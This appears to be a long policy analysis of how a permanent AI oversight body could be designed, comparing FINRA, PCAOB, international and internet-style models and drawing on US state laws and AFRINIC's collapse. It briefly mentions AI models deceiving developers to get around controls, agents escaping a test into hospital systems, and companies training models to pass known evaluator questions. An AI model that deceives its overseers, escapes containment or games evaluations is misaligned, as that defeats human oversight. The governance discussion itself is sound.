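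If a centre stops operating, its members need to know who takes over. Its founding document can name a successor to receive the records, the web address and any remaining money. International organisations have often passed their work to successors. When the International Refugee Organization closed in 1952, for instance, the UN's refugee agency continued many of its activities.

Members could also give the centre an end date, so that it closes unless they renew it. States rarely let a body end this way, and only four of the 218 organisations Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied ended because their treaties expired.

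A successor has to keep some staff ready for a job it may never get, and it may benefit if the centre fails. It is also hard to decide when the successor should step in. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's threshold of ten years without activity suits historical research but would be far too long for AI. However, Gray points out that even unproductive meetings can preserve legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions improve, so closing a body automatically after one quiet year could destroy something useful. A compulsory vote after 12 months without a meeting or publication would be safer.

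### Splits and mistrust

Members who lose patience with a centre may build their own, as several groups did around the CVE register. Copied records with open licences would not prevent this, but they would limit the damage. If three members downloaded the whole record of findings every night, they would still have everything up to the previous evening if the centre closed or the network split. They would also need a licence, because without one they might have no right to republish the record or add to it.

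If a network splits and both sides have a copy of its record, they can at least keep using the same names for old findings. But having a copy also makes it easier to leave, so some members may go when they would otherwise have stayed and argued. AI records are also risky to copy because they may include working methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The network could publish an index showing the model, the date, the type of weakness and whether the developer has fixed it. Two members could hold the dangerous details under a confidentiality agreement.

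Members who no longer trust the centre may leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, using data from 1815 to 2014, found that an organisation can often lose one member without harm but that several departures raise its risk of death. When a region's dominant country leaves, the shock can lead to reform and make the organisation stronger. That may not happen if the United States leaves the International Network, since no reform by the other members could replace American cooperation on access to models.

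Members can check their suspicions against published minutes and budgets. The minutes should record each decision, the vote and the reasons. The budget should list every funder, the amount and the date the money ends. This would also help members foresee a funding crisis. The CVE board could not foresee one because it had not seen the contract that paid for the register.

People speak less freely when they know outsiders will read the minutes, and they may move the real discussion to private messages. Publishing the reasons for a decision without attributing each remark would reduce this problem. Complaints about individuals need more privacy, but the centre should still say what kind of rule the complaint concerns, because Cochrane's early silence about its expulsion of a member encouraged rumours.

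### Direct links between members

Members can also prepare for several of these failures at once by staying in direct contact with one another. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines what happens to much larger networks when they lose some of their nodes, the points that the links connect.

Researchers compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, every node had roughly the same number of links, while in the uneven network, most nodes had only a few and a small number had a great many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest route between the remaining nodes.

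Removing 5% of the nodes at random made no difference to the uneven network, because a random choice nearly always picks a node with few connections. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average route length, and the network broke into fragments once about 18% of nodes had been removed this way. In the even network, how the nodes were chosen hardly mattered, and the network broke up once about 28% had been removed.

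Albert and colleagues then repeated the exercise on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average route length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% of the best-connected nodes broke the network into disconnected pieces.

*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* distinguishes a node that merely has many links from a hub that holds the rest of the network together. For example, an evaluator that talks to everyone is replaceable if the others also talk to each other.

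Suppose a network has ten members that communicate only through a separate centre. The members form 45 pairs, all of which depend on the centre for contact. If one of the 11 organisations closes at random, there is a 10 in 11 chance that it is an ordinary member, and the other nine can carry on as before. But if the centre closes, all 45 pairs lose contact. The centre is also more likely to close than a random member, because it is the obvious target for a minister who wants to cut a budget or a company that wants weaker oversight.

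Now suppose each member also keeps a direct link with two others, so that the ten members form a ring. The table shows what remains after the centre closes, for the ring and two denser arrangements.

| Direct links between members | Pairs that can still reach each other | Longest route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 45 | No route |
| 10, in a ring | 45 of 45 | 5 steps |
| 15, in a ring with each member also linked to the one opposite | 45 of 45 | 3 steps |
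| 45, one for every pair | 45 of 45 | 1 step |

The ring needs few links but is fragile. If one member leaves after the centre has closed, the other nine still form a chain. If two leave, the rest stay connected only if those two were neighbours, which is true of 10 of the 45 possible pairs. The arrangement with 15 links stays connected after the loss of any two members, and it uses a third of the links needed to link every pair. Each link would require an agreement, a named contact on each side and an occasional test message, since a phone number that nobody has tried for three years may no longer work.

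### What the diagram leaves out

In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási write that a system's robustness nearly always depends partly on how the system behaves over time, but they examine only its layout. An oversight network also needs authority, money and trust, which are not rerouted the way messages are.

If only the centre could admit members, the other ten would have no right to admit an eleventh after it failed, even if they still talked every day. They would first have to agree on who decides, and governments that accepted the centre's decisions might not accept theirs. The named successor needs this authority in writing before the centre fails.

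When a central body fails, its funding does not automatically pass to the members. A foundation that gave the centre £600,000 has not promised the members anything, and it may have to assess a new applicant before it can pay anyone else. The original grant agreement could allow any unspent money to pass to a successor.

Trust is probably the hardest thing to replace. In the ring, a report that needs five steps passes through four other organisations. Japan's institute might gladly send a public warning that way but would hesitate to send a working attack method, even if it had trusted the centre with one. To prepare, the members could sign a confidentiality agreement with one another as well as with the centre, and agree who at each institute may open a sensitive report.

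## Proposals for a permanent central body for AI oversight

The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, has no permanent body with the legal power to oversee them. By the end of 2026 it had a voluntary accord and three new state laws that deal with outside assessors, but all four let the company choose its assessor.

### What applies to companies now

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

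Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. A board should see the auditor's report because it can overrule managers who run a weak safety programme, but none of the four layers takes the report outside the company.

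SB 813, one of two laws California's governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to develop, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. Designated organisations must report to the state every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require them to submit their findings about companies.

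AB 1405 is more like a trade licence. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law must first register with the same agency and pay a fee. The auditor gives the company a report, which must state what evidence or access was missing. Auditors may not check their own work. An earlier version, also printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job while working on the audit.

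Of these state laws, only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit. From January 2028, frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

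The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has a safety framework that covers the required subjects and whether the company follows it. Each company writes its own framework and sets its own danger thresholds, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

The Illinois duty to report incidents is also narrower than it looks, because most of the events on its list involve death, injury or damage above $1 billion. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so a similar case would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion applied.

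Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can appoint independent experts to test a model, and the European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice hire outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and send the AI Office a safety report.

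| | Who approves the assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | The company | The company, which does the hiring | A committee of the company's board |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The company, if it wants an assessor | Usually the company | The law does not specify |
| California AB 1405 | A state agency registers auditors but does not endorse them | The company | Usually the company | The company |
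| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, though the law sets qualifications | The company | The company | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form |
| EU AI Act, for official tests | The AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set national rules and require internal risk management and independent outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which described it in late October as still under consideration. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

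If a federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports, Illinois can let companies comply with that law instead of its own. Until then, six companies under the accord will have auditors reporting to six boards, and nobody has the job of comparing the reports.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026, soon after the US government let Anthropic restore the two models the government had forced offline, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent industry standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Internetua's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026) says the government had created CAISSI for this mission.

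FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that supervises American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. More of its board members come from outside the industry than from inside it.

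FINRA also has a government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body can therefore exercise public power in the United States, but only if a government agency supervises it.

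If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, every developer above a certain size would have to join and pay. The body could hire chemists and security researchers at salaries closer to what AI companies pay, write a common test for dangerous biological knowledge, and fine a member that skipped it. A federal agency would approve the test and hear any appeal from the member.

The main advantages of a central body funded by the companies are money and skill. CAISSI has $10 million a year, and six very rich companies could easily provide several times that amount. The body could also update a test in weeks if the supervising agency approved its general methods and left the details to the body's staff.

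A permanent body would also help with a legal problem. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly and set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. American courts have often protected financial firms from antitrust claims over conduct that the SEC actively supervises. An AI body under similar supervision would have a better defence than competitors meeting under a voluntary accord.

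But FINRA's model depends partly on having many members, most of them small. Few would notice a case against one of the others. An AI body might have six large members. If they shared a budget of $120 million equally, each would pay $20 million and would expect to be heard. They would also know that a strict precedent against one of them could soon apply to the rest.

The large members might also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anticompetitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A test that costs $5 million is a small expense for Google but could stop a start-up. Charging smaller developers less would help, but it would not stop the large members from writing the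 test to suit themselves.

FINRA failed seriously in the case of the financier Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. Its staff received repeated warnings about him in the early 2000s but did little, partly because they doubted that FINRA had authority over these products. A central AI body with authority only over products on sale could have a similar gap if AI agents escaped from a test and entered a hospital's computers.

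### The PCAOB and the limits of a levy

Brundage and colleagues instead recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit listed companies. This body would inspect the evaluators OpenAI hires, rather than OpenAI itself as a FINRA for AI would. The government would have final approval over its standards, and the body could punish a careless evaluator by withdrawing its accreditation.

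Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom discredited the accounting profession's self-regulation. The SEC declared it ready to operate about nine months later. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Brokers pay a smaller part. The audit firms it inspects contribute very little, which is a clear advantage over FINRA's arrangement. A central body for AI could collect a similar levy from developers and spend it on supervising evaluators. Developers might still prefer lenient evaluators, but no single developer could cut off the body's funding.

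The PCAOB has nevertheless had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. Some of its staff moved to the audit firm KPMG, which then obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits due for inspection, so its staff could improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company that learned an evaluator's questions in advance could similarly train its model to pass. California's decision to drop the 12-month job ban from AB 1405 therefore removed a useful protection, even if the ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors.

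The levy did not protect the PCAOB from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill of that kind, and the Senate dropped it. Congress could try again with an ordinary bill.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the audit firm EY, to lead the board, and filled most of the other seats with new members. The board's 2026 budget was about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before.

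None of this proves that inspections got worse. A smaller regulator may have cut waste, and an elected government is entitled to change a regulator's priorities. But the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, so it could redirect the PCAOB without changing the levy. A government department could do the same to an AI body with a guaranteed income if that department alone chose the body's leaders. The income would protect the body from the shortage of money CAISSI had, but not from losing its independence as CAISSI did.

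Congress could limit this risk by staggering the board's terms and letting several institutions nominate members, but it probably could not make those members impossible to remove. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down rules that made it very hard to dismiss PCAOB members, because the rules gave the president too little control over people exercising government power.

### An international institution

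A body created by Congress would answer to the American government, which is a drawback for every other country that uses American models. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a call for stronger controls on frontier AI. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*).

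Komaitis counted more than 30 countries supporting the call, while Chatham House counted 20 plus the EU. The difference may come from whether the EU's signature counts for every member state.

The institution could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If an evaluator in Singapore found that a new model could do this, it would send its results to the institution. Other institutes would repeat the test, and governments would meet to decide what to do. The governments would need to agree on the test beforehand, because the developer's home country would have strong reason to dispute it afterwards.

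An international body, unlike an American regulator, could check claims that rival governments would not accept from each other. China is unlikely to trust an American assessment of an American model, and vice versa. An international body would also give countries without leading developers a say in the standards. Intergovernmental organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, so a company could not easily delay its work by suing.

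The institution's authority would depend on the countries where AI developers are based. Baker Botts notes that the US administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what President Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The administration is therefore unlikely to accept binding rules from an international inspector. Without the United States and China, the institution could set standards for governments that mostly buy AI, but it could not inspect most of the laboratories that develop it.

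A permanent body would also take time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in July 1957, more than three and a half years later, even with a superpower as its sponsor. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a treaty would have to define its thresholds in general terms and let technical staff update the tests.

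The signatories could start smaller, with an office that keeps an agreed list of thresholds and can convene a meeting within 48 hours. It would need few staff and no inspection powers. It would be useful mainly if member governments had already agreed on what they might do at the meeting, and the call commits them only to exploring the idea.

### An internet-style network

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing and reporting but has doubts about the proposed institution. He thinks too few organisations have the skill to test a frontier AI model and challenge its maker, and that governments may come to rely on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He argues that a new international headquarters would not fill this gap by itself. He would build up national and regional institutes first and then connect them through common processes.

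His model is internet governance. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards. Five regional registries distribute blocks of the numbers that identify devices and networks. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and the central supply of those numbers. Each has a narrow job, and none runs the whole internet.

Security teams developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was disorganised. An American coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information.

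In AI, a researcher in Nairobi might find a language problem that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss, and an institute elsewhere could repeat the test. To make this work, Komaitis calls for common standards for evaluation and reporting, secure ways to share sensitive information, accreditation for institutes and controlled access to models. The Atlantic Council similarly argues for regional networks and cites the Smart Africa AI Council as an early example.

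A considerable advantage of this design is that it can begin without a treaty or an act of Congress. Two institutes can start using a shared report format as soon as they agree on it. No government could control the whole network by replacing one director, and a failed experiment in one region would not bind the others.

The proposed network's weak point is access to models. Internet engineers could build and test software on their own machines, but an AI institute in Nairobi needs a company in San Francisco to let it see an unreleased model. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and says nobody should simply copy the internet's institutions. Accreditation would show that an institute could handle a model safely, but a developer could still refuse access. The network would therefore need at least one member with legal power over developers, most obviously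 the EU's AI Office.

Another question is what the other members can do when one of these specialised bodies breaks down, as Africa's internet registry, AFRINIC, did for more than three years.

### How AFRINIC broke down

AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, gives African network operators blocks of internet addresses and records who holds them. Between 2013 and 2016 it allocated about 6.2 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. AFRINIC later concluded that Cloud Innovation was using the addresses outside Africa in breach of its agreement. In 2021 it moved to end the company's membership and take the addresses back.

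Cloud Innovation denied any breach and sued. In July 2021 a Mauritian court froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts, so the registry struggled for a time to pay staff and suppliers. Dozens of cases followed, some over elections to AFRINIC's board. The board lost its quorum in 2022 when directors left and nobody could validly replace them. Without a working board, AFRINIC could not appoint a permanent chief executive or approve new policies.

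In September 2023 the court put the registry under a receiver, an outside official authorised to keep it running and organise an election. Members voted in June 2025, but the receiver annulled the result because of a dispute over powers of attorney, which let one person vote on behalf of others. Cloud Innovation then asked the court to wind up AFRINIC. A second election in September 2025 produced a board of eight.

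Most African internet users noticed nothing during the affair. Existing addresses kept working because computers can send messages without contacting the registry, and AFRINIC's staff maintained the records throughout. Those harmed were operators who needed new addresses or a policy change, and members who could not hold anybody to account.

### What the other registries could and could not do

The four other regional registries had good reason to help AFRINIC, since its collapse would have damaged confidence in all of them. They could advise its staff and support it publicly, and they had a joint fund for a registry in financial trouble. ICANN could write to the receiver about the conduct of the election, and it warned in 2025 that it might review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for being a registry.

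But they could not appoint directors, call an election, unfreeze the accounts or give African operators addresses from AFRINIC's supply. The registries had rules from 2001 for recognising a new registry but none for replacing a failed one. Each region had only one registry, and the four that still functioned had no authority in Africa.

Komaitis's design divides responsibility among several bodies, but this does not automatically provide a backup if one fails. Suppose each of five specialised bodies has a 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails within ten years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, compared with 18% for a single central body with the same yearly risk. The chance that all five fail within the decade is about 0.02%. Such a network will have more failures than a single central body, but each will do less harm, provided someone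 can take over the failed body's work.

The registries and ICANN have tried to provide for this. Draft rules published in 2025 would require every registry to undergo regular audits and keep its data in a form that another organisation could use. They would also let ICANN and the other registries withdraw recognition from a registry that persistently failed, and allow a temporary operator to keep services going. These rules would have helped when AFRINIC had no board. They might have helped less with the lawsuits, because a Mauritian court would not have to follow ICANN's rules.

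An AI network would be more vulnerable in two ways. A registry's staff can keep it useful without a board for much longer than an evaluator's staff could, because a record of who holds an internet address can stay correct for years, while an evaluation of an AI model may be out of date in three months. AI companies also have far more money for lawyers than Cloud Innovation had. Any body that can withdraw accreditation or publish a damaging finding should expect a lawsuit and keep some reserves in another country.

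The AFRINIC case is not evidence against all distributed oversight. When AFRINIC's accounts were frozen, the other four regions carried on normally, which they might not have done if the accounts had belonged to a single world registry. AFRINIC's dispute was also over scarce and valuable IP addresses, which an evaluator does not hold.

### The three designs compared

| | FINRA-style body | International institution | Internet-style network |
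|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | A treaty or other agreement between governments | Voluntary standards and contracts, under the law of each member's home country |
| Income | Compulsory fees from developers | Contributions from governments | Each member raises its own |
| Independence from companies | Weak if a few developers pay for it and sit on its board | Fairly strong, except for access to models | Varies by member |
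| Independence from governments | Depends on the supervising agency | Weak if one government pays a large share | Good for the network, but a government can still control its own institute |
| Speed | Possibly under a year after Congress acts | Several years | Immediate for simple agreements, slow for full coverage |
| If the centre fails | A federal agency has to take over | Countries fall back on their own institutes | One region or function stops unless another member may take it over |

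Of the three bodies, only the FINRA-style one could quickly make American developers cooperate, and it would do so by giving them a large role in their own oversight. Congress could keep the compulsory fees but, as FINRA does, deny the companies a majority on the board. It could also combine the fees with the PCAOB's task, so that the body supervised evaluators, who would judge the companies. Developers would then have less control over the findings, though the body would have to stop them from choosing the most lenient accredited evaluator.

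The designs could also work together. An American body that accredits evaluators could be one member of an international network, and foreign institutes could use its reports without accepting its authority. An international office could later convene governments to discuss findings that several members had confirmed. If the American body lost its independence, the other members would lose a good source of reports but could continue their own tests.

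Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028, and California must have its criteria for verification organisations ready by the same month. If a federal body took nine months to start work, as the PCAOB did, Congress would have to create it by about April 2027 for it to be running by then. Otherwise companies and their auditors will begin under state rules and develop their own practices, which a later national body would have to accept or undo.
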